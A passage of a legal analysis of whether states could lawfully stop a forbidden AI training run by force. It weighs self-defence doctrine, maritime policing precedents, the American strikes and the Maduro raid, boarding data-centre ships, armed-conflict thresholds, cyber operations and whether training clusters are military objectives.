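State practice grew quickly after 11 September 2001. The Security Council recognised the right of self-defence the next day without attributing the attacks to any state, and the United States went to war against al-Qaeda in Afghanistan and the Taliban government that sheltered it. In 2002 Russia also invoked self-defence against Chechen fighters in Georgia. States made this argument most fully when an American-led coalition bombed Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. In 2014 the United States wrote to the UN that Syria "cannot and will not confront these safe havens effectively itself".

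Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, draws on a 2016 survey by Deeks and Elena Chachko. The survey lists ten states that had expressly endorsed the doctrine, including the United States, Britain, Germany, Turkey and Australia, and three that had done so implicitly. France, Denmark and Norway preferred to cite Security Council resolutions on Islamic State. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba rejected the doctrine. Russia is among the ten because of its 2002 letter, but by 2014 it was insisting that such operations need the host's consent or a Council mandate.

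The International Court of Justice has given the doctrine little support. In 2004 it advised on the legality of the barrier that Israel was building in the West Bank, which Israel defended partly as protection against attacks by Palestinian groups. The Court described Article 51 as recognising self-defence when one state attacks another, and noted that Israel had not blamed the attacks on a foreign state. It added that the threat came from territory Israel controlled, which leaves room to argue that the opinion was narrow. Three judges objected that Article 51 does not require the attacker to be a state.

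The Court was more careful in its 2005 judgment on Uganda's troops in the Congo, which also dealt with withdrawn consent. Uganda claimed self-defence against rebels based in eastern Congo. The Court rejected this claim because it could not attribute the rebels' attacks to the Congolese state. It declined to decide whether a state may ever defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces, but held that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the limits in the article.

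The doctrine is not settled law, because only ten of more than 190 states have expressly endorsed it, and several of those belong to the same coalition. But it has enough powerful supporters that enforcers would be tempted to use it.

The "unwilling or unable" doctrine would not help enforcing states in Case 2, because nobody has mounted an armed attack. Al-Qaeda had killed nearly 3,000 people, and Islamic State held cities and was organising killings abroad, whereas the developer is running a computation on rented chips. Most of the doctrine's supporters would also accept an imminent attack, but a forbidden training run is not evidence of one. The host's refusal matters only once an attack has occurred or is imminent, when it determines whether the victim must leave the response to the local authorities. The host in Case 2 is also unwilling in a different sense from the doctrine's, since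 it is refusing to enforce a limit that it may never have accepted.

Terranova, who applies the doctrine to AI, also assumes that an armed attack has occurred. She expects armed groups to use AI weapons that poor countries will be unable to stop, and fears that the word "unable" would then expose those countries to repeated foreign intervention. She would drop "unable" and keep "unwilling". Her reform would not protect the host in Case 2 if the company's model later began causing deaths abroad on the scale of a military attack. Supporters of the doctrine could then argue for a strike on the data centre, provided the host had refused a request to act and destroying the site would stop the attack.

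### Calling it policing

Enforcers might instead describe the raid as police work, in which a few officers with a warrant disconnect the cluster and leave. International tribunals distinguish law enforcement from the use of force between states, mostly in disputes about ships.

In March 1995 Canadian patrol vessels chased the Spanish trawler *Estai* on the high seas off Newfoundland, boarded it and arrested the captain, to protect fish stocks just outside Canada's own waters. Spain took the case to the International Court of Justice and argued that this was a use of force contrary to Article 2(4). But when Canada accepted the Court's jurisdiction, it had excluded disputes about conservation measures in that area and their enforcement. The Court held by twelve votes to five that the exclusion applied (International Court of Justice, 1998). It said that enforcement, in its ordinary meaning,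 includes boarding, inspection, arrest and the minimum force needed for them. Canadian regulations fitted that description because they required warning shots first, and allowed force only if officers could not board by less violent means. The judgment helps to show what policing looks like, but the Court did not decide whether Canada had a right to police the *Estai*.

Guinea behaved much worse in October 1997, when one of its patrol boats arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker from Saint Vincent and the Grenadines that had been selling fuel to fishing boats off the Guinean coast. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 July 1999* (1999) describes officers firing live ammunition at a slow, heavily laden ship without a warning signal. Once aboard, they fired indiscriminately although nobody resisted, and severely injured two people. The tribunal held that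 states must avoid force in such arrests as far as possible, and use no more than is reasonable and necessary. It also held that Guinea had no right to apply its customs laws in that part of the sea, so even an arrest without force would have been unlawful. Yet it treated Guinea's actions as illegal and excessive policing, and did not find a breach of Article 2(4).

In June 2000, Surinamese navy gunboats ordered a drilling rig out of waters that both Suriname and Guyana claimed. They fired no shots. A small Canadian oil company had leased the rig and was drilling under a Guyanese concession, according to Inter Press Service. In the *Guyana/Suriname* award of 2007, the arbitrators accepted that law enforcement may involve some force, but they found the navy's conduct "more akin to a threat of military action" and held that it breached the UN Charter. They also rejected Suriname's defence that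 this was a lawful countermeasure, because countermeasures cannot involve force. International Law Observer's *Guyana Suriname arbitration under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention* notes a dispute about whether arbitrators appointed under a law of the sea treaty could rule on the Charter.

These decisions suggest a rough test, although no tribunal has set it out as a formula. An operation is lawful policing if the acting state has legal power to enforce law in that place, its officers use minimum force, and there is no dispute between states behind it. The last condition is the least certain, because the Court classed the boarding as enforcement even though Canada and Spain were openly in dispute over fishing, although it did so only to interpret Canada's exclusion. But the condition explains why Suriname lost even though it fired no shots. Both governments claimed the same waters, and the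 company was there only because Guyana had licensed it.

A raid in Case 2 fails this test. A foreign warrant gives officers no power inside the host state, and the host's refusal has turned the matter into a dispute between governments. Restraint during the raid can still affect how serious the wrong is. If two unarmed technicians slipped into the building and switched off the cluster, the host could complain of a violation of sovereignty, but it would have trouble showing that anyone had used force against it.

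The Security Council considered a similar case in 1960, after Israeli agents abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina. According to Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela*, the Council's resolution described a violation of sovereignty and asked Israel to make appropriate reparation. If the technicians came by helicopter, with soldiers to hold off the local police, the enforcers would be using force against the host state, whatever they called the operation.

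### The American boat strikes

Since September 2025, the United States has described its attacks on suspected drug boats as self-defence and its seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, as law enforcement.

The first boat strike killed 11 people. The military hit the boat again while two survivors were trying to climb back on, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people*. By late October 2026 the strikes had killed at least 240 people in more than 70 attacks in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, and the government had published little evidence about its targets. President Trump says the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. In October 2025 the American representative told the Security Council that Trump had determined the cartels' actions amounted to an armed attack on the country.

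The lawyers writing for Just Security reply that drug trafficking has never been counted as an armed attack. A shipment leads to a death only after it passes through distributors and street dealers to a buyer who chooses to take the drug, and the cartels do not want to kill their customers. Tidball-Binz, Saul and Katrougalos (2025), writing as independent UN experts in *Unprovoked lethal strikes by the United States against vessels at sea*, said the US strikes appeared to be unlawful killings ordered by a government without any legal process. Saul went further in a September 2026 report, finding that the strikes "plausibly constitute crimes against humanity", according to The Rio Times' *US Strike Kills Six on Caribbean Boat* (2026).

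The campaign continues, with a strike on 30 November, the first in about a month, killing six people. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in September that the United States would seek its regional allies' approval for such attacks, but he did not rule out acting alone. The Pentagon's watchdog is examining whether commanders followed their own targeting procedures, but not whether the strikes are legal. Ecuadorian fishermen have sued over one of the strikes.

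Enforcers would have to stretch the term "armed attack" to cover an AI company, much as the American argument stretches it to cover drug trafficking. Their case would be even weaker, because drugs already kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, while an unfinished training run has killed nobody and several things would have to go wrong before it did.

The United States could not easily justify the strikes as law enforcement. Its Coast Guard has stopped drug boats for decades by chasing them, disabling their engines and arresting the crews. Destroying a boat and its crew without first trying to stop it is not minimum force, even if the state had the right to board.

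### The seizure of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American special forces captured Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas while aircraft struck military sites in the city. The operation took less than half an hour, and Venezuelan officials reported at least 80 deaths. Two days later the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the Security Council that it had been "a law enforcement operation in furtherance of lawful indictments". Rubio said that the bombing had protected the people making the arrest. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Maduro's Capture Was Not a Legal "Law Enforcement Operation"* (2026), which quotes Waltz, argues that calling the operation law enforcement does not make it any more lawful.

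The Justice Department had prepared a legal memorandum in December. *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that, according to the memorandum, the president has an inherent constitutional power to order arrests abroad. The memorandum builds on a 1989 opinion by William Barr, later Trump's attorney general, according to Bertrand and Cohen of CNN. Even if the department is right about the American constitution, that would not give the United States any rights in Venezuela, because a state cannot enlarge its powers abroad through its own domestic law.

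The raid fails the test for policing on three counts. The United States could make arrests in Venezuela only with the consent of the government in effective control there. Just Security points out that this applied to Maduro's government even though Washington did not recognise it and his last election had been neither free nor fair. Police may use deadly force only against an immediate threat of death or serious injury, which does not cover bombing military bases in advance. The operation was also plainly part of a dispute between states, since Trump announced afterwards that the United States would "run" Venezuela.

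In the nearest precedent, American troops invaded Panama in 1989 and captured its ruler, Manuel Noriega. The United States could at least claim an invitation from the country's elected leader, but the UN General Assembly still called the invasion a flagrant violation of international law. After the Caracas raid, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of a dangerous precedent, but the American veto ruled out any action by the Security Council.

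Maduro and Flores have pleaded not guilty and argue that they are immune from prosecution. Law360's *Maduro Gets 2027 Trial Date, Plans To Challenge Indictment* reports that the trial will take place in 2027. Prosecutors asked the court on 30 November to reject the immunity claim, and the judge will hear argument on 17 December, according to The Rio Times' *US Prosecutors Say Maduro Has No Immunity* (2026).

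The outcome of a trial would be little guide to whether the raid was lawful. In 1992, despite Mexico's protests, the US Supreme Court allowed the trial of a Mexican doctor whom kidnappers had brought to Texas at the instigation of American drug agents. Enforcers who abducted a laboratory's chief engineer might therefore win a conviction at home and still owe the host state reparation. An engineer lacks a head of state's immunity, which removes one objection to the arrest, but the host state has the same territorial rights in either case.

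### A data centre on a ship

No state owns the high seas, so in Case 4 the enforcers would not be policing another country's land. But the ship has similar protection, because Article 92 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives its flag state exclusive authority over it on the high seas, except where that convention or another treaty provides otherwise.

The country where the company is headquartered cannot board the ship just because the owners or engineers are its citizens. In the *Saiga* case, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated a ship, everything on it and everyone involved in its operations as a single unit linked to the flag state, whatever their nationality. Other states also cannot ignore the flag because the company picked it for convenience. The convention requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag, but the tribunal held that other states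 cannot challenge a registration because that link is missing. The home state can still arrest its citizens when they come ashore.

Article 110 of the convention lists the occasions on which a warship may board a foreign merchant ship without the flag state's permission. It needs reasonable grounds to suspect one of the following:

- piracy
- slave trading
- unauthorised broadcasting
- that the ship has no nationality
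- that the ship, despite a foreign flag or a refusal to show one, really has the same nationality as the warship

Training an AI model is not on the list, but the entry on broadcasting came from a problem similar to Case 4. From about 1960, pirate radio ships anchored just outside territorial waters, where national licensing laws did not apply, and broadcast pop music and advertising to northern Europe. The negotiators of the 1982 convention responded by allowing any state that could receive an unauthorised broadcast to arrest those responsible and seize the equipment. The rule covers only radio and television meant for the public, so it would not cover a satellite link between the data centre and its customers. But it shows that states will create a new ground for boarding when enough of them object to what a ship is being used for.

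The simplest course in Case 4 is to ask the flag state for permission to board. It belongs to the AI treaty and has no navy, so it may willingly agree. States already have a model for this in the fight against weapons smuggling. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped the *So San*, a cargo ship flying no flag, and found North Korean missiles hidden under sacks of cement. The missiles were bound for Yemen, no law forbade the sale, and the United States let the ship continue.

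The following year President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments cooperate to intercept such cargoes. The initiative itself creates no legal powers, but under it the United States has signed ship-boarding agreements with eleven flag states, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have three of the largest shipping registers. The agreement with Liberia, signed in 2004, allows American officers to board if Liberia has not answered a request within two hours, so in an emergency they would not have to wait indefinitely for a reply.

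These agreements cover weapons of mass destruction and related equipment, so an AI treaty would need its own boarding clause. The clause should also say what officers may do once on board. The Spanish sailors had good grounds to stop the *So San* but no law to enforce against its cargo. The flag state in Case 4 has never applied the ceiling to its ships, so a boarding party could find the run in progress but no offence to enforce against. The clause could let the officers switch off the cluster and hold the ship until the flag state decides what to do with it.

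If the flag state refuses, it may be breaking the treaty, but that by itself gives nobody a right to board. Nor does the flag state's lack of a navy, because the "unwilling or unable" doctrine requires an armed attack, at sea as on land. Enforcers could try to justify a boarding as a countermeasure. This would be risky, because they would have to retreat or use force if the crew resisted, and the Guyana tribunal rejected the countermeasure defence even for a threat of force.

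The Security Council can override the flag state. In June 2016 it adopted Resolution 2292, which authorised states to inspect ships on the high seas off Libya if they had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the arms embargo. The inspecting state first had to make good-faith efforts to obtain the flag state's consent, but could legally proceed if the flag state refused. Inspectors could seize any arms they found.

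In practice, governments have been more cautious than the text requires. In November 2020, German troops under European Union command boarded a Turkish cargo ship, the *Roseline A*, after Turkey did not answer a request within the time allowed. When Turkey objected, they stopped the search and left. A resolution for Case 4 would need to state explicitly that boarding may proceed despite the flag state's objection, and that officers may shut down the chips as well as inspect them.

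A company that flew no flag to escape regulation would make enforcement easier, because any warship may board a ship without nationality. A ship could also lose its nationality if the flag state struck it off the register, or be treated as having none under Article 92 if it switched between flags for convenience. Lawyers disagree about what the warship may do after boarding. British and American courts have held that any state may seize such a ship because no state can complain on its behalf. In 1948 Britain's Privy Council applied this reasoning to the *Asya*, which the Royal Navy had intercepted on the high seas while it was carrying Jewish refugees to Palestine. Other lawyers think the boarding state needs some further connection, such as a treaty or the crew's nationality, before it can seize the ship or put anyone on trial.

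The people on board keep their rights even if the ship has no flag. Just Security describes the boats that the United States has been sinking as stateless and does not accuse it of breaching Article 2(4) by attacking them, but still calls the killings murder. Officers who boarded an unflagged data centre could lawfully cut the power and, on the British and American view, tow it into port, but they could not sink it with its engineers inside.

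## Belligerent status: when enforcement becomes armed conflict

An operation to stop a training run can start an armed conflict even if the UN Charter permits it. Once it does, the laws of war apply to everyone in the conflict and the enforcers are belligerents, so the other side may lawfully shoot at their soldiers and bomb their bases. Governments that send troops to a data centre cannot choose to be treated as police instead, though they would much prefer it.

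### How a conflict begins

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 share Article 2, which applies them to declared wars and to "any other armed conflict" between states, even if one side denies that there is a war. The conventions do not define "armed conflict", an omission that was deliberate according to *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC's 1952 commentary explained that a state could always pretend that its attack was a police action or legitimate self-defence, and that the words "armed conflict" make this harder.

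The usual definition of armed conflict comes from the Yugoslavia tribunal's 1995 decision in *Tadić*, which appears in *Armed conflict*, part of a database run by the tribunal's successor, IRMCT. An armed conflict exists "whenever there is a resort to armed force between States", or when there is protracted violence between a government and an organised armed group or between two such groups.

The threshold for armed conflict between states is very low. The ICRC sets no minimum duration or number of casualties. One state's attack on another's territory, population or infrastructure is enough, even if the other state does not fire back. Attacks made by mistake or by private persons acting on their own do not count.

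The threshold for armed conflict is much higher for violence between a state and a private group than for violence between states. The group must be organised, with some kind of command structure and the ability to sustain military operations, and the fighting must be intense. The ICRC considers it extremely unlikely that a single use of force would be intense enough.

The International Law Association (2010) reviewed the violence since the Second World War and concluded that even between states, fighting must be organised and intense to count as armed conflict. It did not want a border scuffle to give states the powers of belligerents, which include killing without warning, detaining people without trial and seizing cargo on the high seas. The ICRC replies that the conventions exist to protect people, so they should apply from the first use of force.

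A single missile fired into an unstaffed server hall would meet the ICRC's test for armed conflict but probably not the ILA's. International tribunals have generally sided with the ICRC, so enforcers would be unwise to rely on the ILA's higher threshold. But no central authority classifies conflicts, so the enforcers and the host state would each have to decide which law governed their own operations, and they could easily disagree.

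### What changes for the enforcers

Just Security's *Is President Maduro a Prisoner of War?* (2026) explains that in an armed conflict between states, either side may attack the other's combatants at any time because of their status, whatever they are doing. The laws of war would therefore let the host attack the enforcers' pilots at an airbase in their own country as well as above the data centre. The host would still need a right under the Charter to use force at all, but an unlawful strike by the enforcers would probably give it one.

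Captured soldiers become prisoners of war. The host must treat them humanely and let the ICRC visit them. It may not punish them simply for having fought, and it must send them home after active hostilities end. It can still prosecute them for war crimes, or for ordinary crimes they committed before capture.

Belligerent status is sometimes better for enforcers than the alternative, being treated as criminals. When French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, there was no armed conflict, so New Zealand prosecuted the two it caught, and a court sentenced each to ten years for manslaughter. Without an armed conflict, a foreign "police" team that shot its way into a data centre could similarly face murder charges.

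Even in an armed conflict, soldiers can lose their privileges by hiding who they are. In 1942 the US Supreme Court held that German saboteurs who had landed in uniform and then changed into civilian clothes were unlawful combatants and could be tried by a military commission. A team that entered the site disguised as cooling engineers would run the same risk.

According to the tribunal's decision in IRMCT's *Temporal scope*, the laws of war apply throughout the territory of the warring states and continue after the shooting stops, until a general conclusion of peace. The ICRC treats a conflict as over when military operations have stably ended, including any troop movements that suggest the fighting may resume. A half-hour raid could therefore leave two countries in an armed conflict for weeks. The conventions would also protect the host's citizens living in the enforcers' countries, as Just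 Security pointed out for Venezuelans in the United States after the raid on Caracas.

Enforcers who stay to guard the chips may take on the duties of an occupying power. A foreign army occupies all or part of a territory if it is there without consent, has made the local government unable to exercise its powers there, and can exercise authority in its place. A force that held a large data centre campus for months might meet that test and have to look after the people living under its control. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans permanent occupation but does not mention temporary occupation.

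### Neutral states

An armed conflict also imposes duties on neutral countries. Under a 1907 Hague convention, a neutral state must not let either side move troops or munitions across its territory, and it must intern belligerent soldiers who enter. A similar rule applies to military aircraft. If the shortest route to the data centre crossed a neutral country, that country would have to turn the enforcers' bombers away or give up its neutrality.

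Switzerland has applied these rules in recent wars. It refused American military flights connected with the invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the Security Council had not authorised. In 2011 it let coalition forces cross its territory for the operation in Libya, which the Council had authorised. Article 2(5) of the UN Charter supports the distinction because it requires members to assist the UN in any action it takes under the Charter and not to help the target of enforcement.

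Helping the enforcers is riskier without a Security Council mandate. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression covers a state that lets another use its territory to commit aggression against a third state. A country that lent its airfield for an unlawful strike could therefore share responsibility for it.

Neutrality can also work against the enforcers. The 1907 rules do not oblige a neutral state to stop private companies from selling military supplies to a belligerent, so its chip suppliers could keep selling to the host. The enforcers' warships could intercept some of that cargo at sea as contraband if it would help the host fight. States disagree about whether neutrality applies automatically to a brief conflict, and many would probably avoid invoking it for a single raid.

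### The argument that enforcers are police

Supporters of enforcement could object that the operation is policing rather than war. A police officer who raids a building acts for the community under a law that binds both the officer and the owner, and the owner has no right to shoot back. On this view, soldiers who carry out a Security Council mandate or a nearly universal treaty are in the same position, and it would be perverse to give the lawbreaker equal rights in the fight. In 1952 a committee of the American Society of International Law similarly concluded that the UN could choose the laws of war that suited its purposes.

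The comparison fails when the other side has an army. If soldiers on the unlawful side had no protection, they would have little reason to spare prisoners or civilians. Each government would also claim to be the lawful one. The host in Case 2 would say it was defending its territory against an attack, and no judge could decide in time who was right.

The laws of war bind both sides equally. The ICRC treats the operation's legality and motive as irrelevant to whether an armed conflict exists. A Security Council mandate can make an attack lawful under the UN Charter, but the laws of war still apply to it.

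The American government accepted this distinction in private before the Caracas raid of January 2026, which it publicly described as law enforcement. Pompilio reports that the Justice Department argued in a memorandum that the operation was consistent with international law. But Just Security quotes the department as writing in the same memorandum that the operation "will constitute an armed conflict under international law". The raid involved 150 crewed and uncrewed aircraft and a substantial gun battle. The Cipher Brief argues that officials defending the raid confused a law enforcement objective with a law enforcement operation. Likewise, an air assault on a data centre would not become a law enforcement operation merely because it was meant to stop a crime.

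After the 1989 invasion of Panama, the U.S. government called the fighting "hostilities" rather than an armed conflict. In *United States v. Noriega* (1992), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found that, "however the government wishes to label it", the fighting was clearly an armed conflict, and accepted that Manuel Noriega was a prisoner of war. Nicolás Maduro demanded the same status at his first hearing.

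A treaty cannot solve the problem through definitions either. Under both the *If Anyone Builds It* draft and the version by Scher and colleagues, the parties would agree not to construe Protective Actions as aggression. That promise concerns the right to use force and to respond to it. It does not affect the Geneva Conventions. They allow special agreements between states only if these do not reduce the protection of prisoners, the wounded or civilians, and protected people cannot give up their rights under the conventions. Two governments could therefore agree not to retaliate over a Protective Action, but they could not agree to strip captured soldiers of prisoner-of-war status.

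Article 103 of the Charter gives a Security Council resolution a stronger claim to override other treaties. Some lawyers think that the Council could use this to set aside parts of the laws of war, but it would need to say so very clearly, because it regularly demands that armed forces respect those laws.

### Forces acting under a UN mandate

The police argument has been most plausible for forces acting for the United Nations. In June 1950, days after North Korea invaded the South, President Harry Truman agreed with a reporter that the American response could be called a police action under the United Nations. The Security Council had recommended that members help South Korea, and it soon allowed the American-led command to fly the UN flag. The fighting lasted three years, and the command held more than 130,000 prisoners. A dispute over whether to send prisoners home against their will delayed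 the armistice by more than a year.

Libya in 2011 is a closer model for an attack on a data centre, because the mandate was limited and the coalition did not aim to conquer the country. Resolution 1973 authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but excluded a foreign occupation force. A UN commission of inquiry nevertheless found that the air strikes had created an international armed conflict between Libya and the states taking part. The same reasoning would apply if the Security Council authorised an air strike on one forbidden cluster.

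A UN force can also become a belligerent gradually. In July 1960 the UN sent peacekeepers to the newly independent Congo at its government's request. The province of Katanga had just seceded, with support from Belgium and money from Union Minière, a mining company. At first the peacekeepers could shoot only in self-defence, but in February 1961 the Council permitted force as a last resort to prevent civil war. That September, Katangese troops under mercenary officers besieged a company of about 155 Irish peacekeepers at Jadotville, captured them when they ran out of ammunition and water, and held them for about five weeks. The UN defeated the secession in January 1963, and later paid Belgium $1.5 million for injuries and damage its citizens had suffered.

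Because the government had consented, the UN was not fighting the Congolese state, but it was still in a conflict with Katanga's army. The UN was in a similar position in 2013, when the Council created an "intervention brigade" of about 3,000 soldiers in eastern Congo and told it to neutralise armed groups. The brigade helped the Congolese army defeat the M23 rebels that November. Most lawyers regard the brigade as a party to that conflict, although they disagree about whether the rest of the UN mission was one too.

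Who becomes a party to the conflict matters to states that lend troops. The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts in 2015* (2015) addressed the question because more multinational forces were receiving mandates likely to draw them into existing conflicts. Under the approach in the ICRC's later paper, the answer depends on who has command and control of the military operations. The contributing states are the parties if they retain it, but the international organisation is the party if they have largely transferred it to that organisation. Sometimes both are parties. An AI agency that directed its own strike force could therefore itself become a belligerent.

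The 1994 Convention on the Safety of United Nations and Associated Personnel requires its parties to make it a crime to murder, kidnap or attack the personnel it covers. Anyone who captures them must release them promptly and may not interrogate them. By contrast, captors may hold prisoners of war until active hostilities end.

However, Article 2(2) of the 1994 convention excludes a UN operation if all of the following are true:

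- The Security Council authorised it as an enforcement action under Chapter VII.
- Any of its personnel are fighting as combatants against organised armed forces.
- The law of international armed conflict applies.

The word "any" puts the legal protection of unarmed staff on a mixed mission at risk. Suppose the Council sent a single UN operation to a host state that opposed it, with a battalion to seize the data centre and unarmed specialists to examine the chips. Once the battalion fought the host's army, the specialists would lose the convention's protection too, though they would still be civilians under the laws of war.

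Arsanjani, in *Convention on the Safety of United Nations and Associated Personnel*, explains that the drafters meant the convention to stop applying where the laws of war begin, but concedes that the exclusion's effect is not entirely clear. The Congo brigade, for example, fought rebels with the government's consent, so the law of *international* armed conflict did not apply between them. Read literally, the exclusion therefore did not cover the brigade. The convention still protected its soldiers, and a rebel who returned their fire might be committing a crime under it. That result comes close to treating UN soldiers as police, but it is hard to reconcile with equal treatment of the two sides.

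A bulletin from Secretary-General Kofi Annan (United Nations, 1999) requires UN forces to follow the main rules of the laws of war while they are actively engaged as combatants, "to the extent and for the duration of their engagement". Peacekeepers keep their protected status only as long as they are entitled to the protection that civilians receive. The bulletin covers troops under UN command, so it would not govern a coalition that had the Security Council's permission but was not under UN command. Because it is an internal instruction, it also cannot stop an opponent from treating UN troops as combatants between battles.

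### The four test cases

In Case 1 the host state has asked for help. The ICRC accepts that no armed conflict arises between the states as long as the host has not withdrawn its consent and the foreign force stays within the limits of that consent. The enforcers would still have to consider whether they were in an armed conflict with the company.

The company's security guards have some features of an organised armed group, such as a headquarters, a chain of command and the ability to negotiate with one voice. But guards with pistols cannot plan and sustain military operations, and a shoot-out at the gate would be far too brief to count as armed conflict. The raid is police work, so the police limits on lethal force apply. A company could in principle raise an army. Wagner, a Russian private military company, had thousands of fighters and shot down several Russian military aircraft during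 its mutiny in June 2023. An AI developer protected by such a force would need different treatment.

Case 2 is more difficult. The enforcers' aircraft destroy the company's cluster but touch nothing that belongs to the host government. Under the ICRC's *Commentary of 2016 Article 2 Application of the Convention* (2016), this is still an armed intrusion into the host state's sphere of sovereignty, "amounting to an international armed conflict" between the states. Private ownership of the cluster doesn't change this, because the building is on the host's territory and the people inside are part of its population.

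The contrary view is that an armed conflict exists only between those who are fighting each other. When the United States bombed Islamic State in Syria without the government's consent, it did not consider itself in conflict with that government. Askary and Hosseinnejad (2026) object more narrowly. They accept that the first shot between states is usually enough to start an international armed conflict, but deny that one state's targeted killing of military personnel in a third country automatically does so. They argue that applying the rule in such cases would defeat the humane purpose of the conventions.

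The ICRC's view suits Case 2 better, because the host has refused entry and its own people and infrastructure are at risk. But the contrary view would not help the enforcers much. In Syria the United States was in an armed conflict with Islamic State, but the company in Case 2 is not an armed group, so if the enforcers are not in a conflict with the host, they are not in one with anybody. The police rules on lethal force would then apply, and the enforcers could not bomb a building with people inside. Just Security reaches the same conclusion about the American strikes on drug boats, which it does not regard as an armed conflict.

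A smaller operation might avoid a conflict in Case 2. Two unarmed technicians who switched off the cluster and left would have used no armed force. If soldiers came with them and fought the local police, the fighting would meet the ICRC's test, because the test does not depend on which state organs fight.

Case 3 is the clearest, because the enforcers would be attacking a defence ministry's own site. Even the ILA would probably find a conflict if the guards fought back for any length of time. The government might have consented to force in advance by signing the draft treaty's Article XII, but under the ICRC's approach consent prevents a conflict only while it lasts. A government whose troops are firing on the enforcers has in practice withdrawn it. The laws of war would then protect the wounded on both sides, even if lawyers still disputed whether the treaty allowed the government to withdraw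 its consent.

In Case 4, boarding the ship with the flag state's permission does not start an armed conflict, and boarding it over the flag state's objection does not necessarily start one either. The ICRC accepts that not every use of force between states at sea is an armed conflict, and gives the example of coast guards who meet resistance when they board another state's vessel over suspected illegal fishing. A restrained boarding of a private data centre ship resembles that, even if the enforcers had no right to board. If a warship sank the vessel, that would be much more likely to start an armed conflict with the flag state, even though that state has no navy to respond with. If the ship had no flag, there would be no opposing state, and police rules would again bind the enforcers.

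### Purely cyber operations

A cyber operation can start an armed conflict even if no troops cross a border. In Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC’s GC IV 2025 Commentary*, Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn Manual, agrees with the ICRC that this happens when one state's operation has effects similar to those of an ordinary attack. Enforcers who used malicious software to burn out 150,000 chips would therefore probably be in an armed conflict with the host state.

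The law is unsettled if the operation only stops the chips from working. The ICRC is waiting to see how states treat such cases. Schmitt thinks any cyber operation that counts as an "attack" under the laws of war is enough to start a conflict, but the Tallinn experts could not agree on what an attack is. Some required physical effects, while others accepted a loss of functionality but disagreed about how much loss was required. A two-week pause that left the hardware intact would fall within that disagreement.

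The Tallinn experts were divided about whether Stuxnet started an armed conflict, even though it wrecked centrifuges. One reason for caution is that if a few days of sabotage made two states belligerents, their soldiers could lawfully attack each other while the public knew nothing about the conflict.

The legal status of a cyber operation also depends on the operation around it. Everyone agrees that the laws of war cover a cyber operation connected with an existing conflict. The United States reportedly used cyber tools along with other weapons to black out parts of Caracas and clear a path for its helicopters. If enforcers disabled a data centre's alarms so that commandos could enter, they could not treat the hacking as a separate, peaceful measure.

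### Arrangements that lower the risk

Consent at the time of the operation is the most reliable protection, and it is stronger if the host's own officers lead. Under "shiprider" agreements, for example, officers from small island states travel on American patrol ships and board suspected smugglers' vessels under their own country's authority. Host police could enter a data centre in the same way, with foreign engineers advising them. But the host would control the timing and learn the plan in advance, and a sympathetic official could warn the developer or, in Case 3, might be the developer.

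If the host agreed to chips with an off switch, enforcers could stop a training run without sending anyone. This avoids armed force, but someone has to build reliable switches and install them before the dispute. A reversible cyber interruption needs less preparation, but it leaves the enforcers exposed to the legal uncertainty, and the developer may be able to restart within days.

Placing the troops under real UN command would move much of the legal exposure from the contributing states to the UN. Few governments would agree to this, because they would have to let the UN choose targets and direct their soldiers in an attack. The ICRC observes that states never transfer command completely. Even under UN command, the force would be a belligerent if it fought the host state's army.

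Keeping the inspectors separate from any soldiers is more practical. The 1994 convention can protect staff of the UN's specialised agencies and the International Atomic Energy Agency who work in the area of a UN operation. It does not automatically cover a new AI agency outside the UN system, so the founders should either make the agency a specialised agency or arrange for the UN to assign the agency's staff to the operation. Arsanjani notes that many states that host UN operations have not joined the convention. In 2002 the General Assembly recommended including the convention's key provisions in the UN's agreements with host countries, and an AI treaty could also include them.

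Separation reduces the agency's influence over any military action, and the agency must be careful about what it shares. In December 1998 the UN's weapons inspectors left Iraq just before the American and British bombing. Newspapers reported the following month that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on the Iraqi government. The UN replaced the inspection body a year later, and its inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

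## Data centres and their staff as targets, and liability for mistakes

Even if the enforcers become belligerents, they may not destroy whatever they like. The laws of war let them attack military objectives and require them to spare civilian objects. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective in two parts:

- The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. "Use" refers to the present and "purpose" to intended future use.
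- Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

The United States, Israel and Iran never joined the protocol. The definition binds them anyway, because there is little doubt that it reflects customary law, according to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate*.

### How the test applies to a training cluster

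In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt conclude that a data centre meets the definition if it stores military intelligence, supports the planning of operations, or trains and runs AI for the armed forces. The particular site has to be serving the military, or be almost certain to do so later, so a contract between its owner and an army is not enough.

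The company in Case 2 is training a general model for paying customers, and its cluster contributes nothing to any army. The definition of a military objective concerns military action, so the cluster does not meet it, even though the model may be dangerous enough to threaten the whole world. The cluster is therefore a civilian object, and attacking it is unlawful however few people the attack would kill. As Just Security explains, the question of whether civilian harm is excessive arises only once an object has qualified as a military objective.

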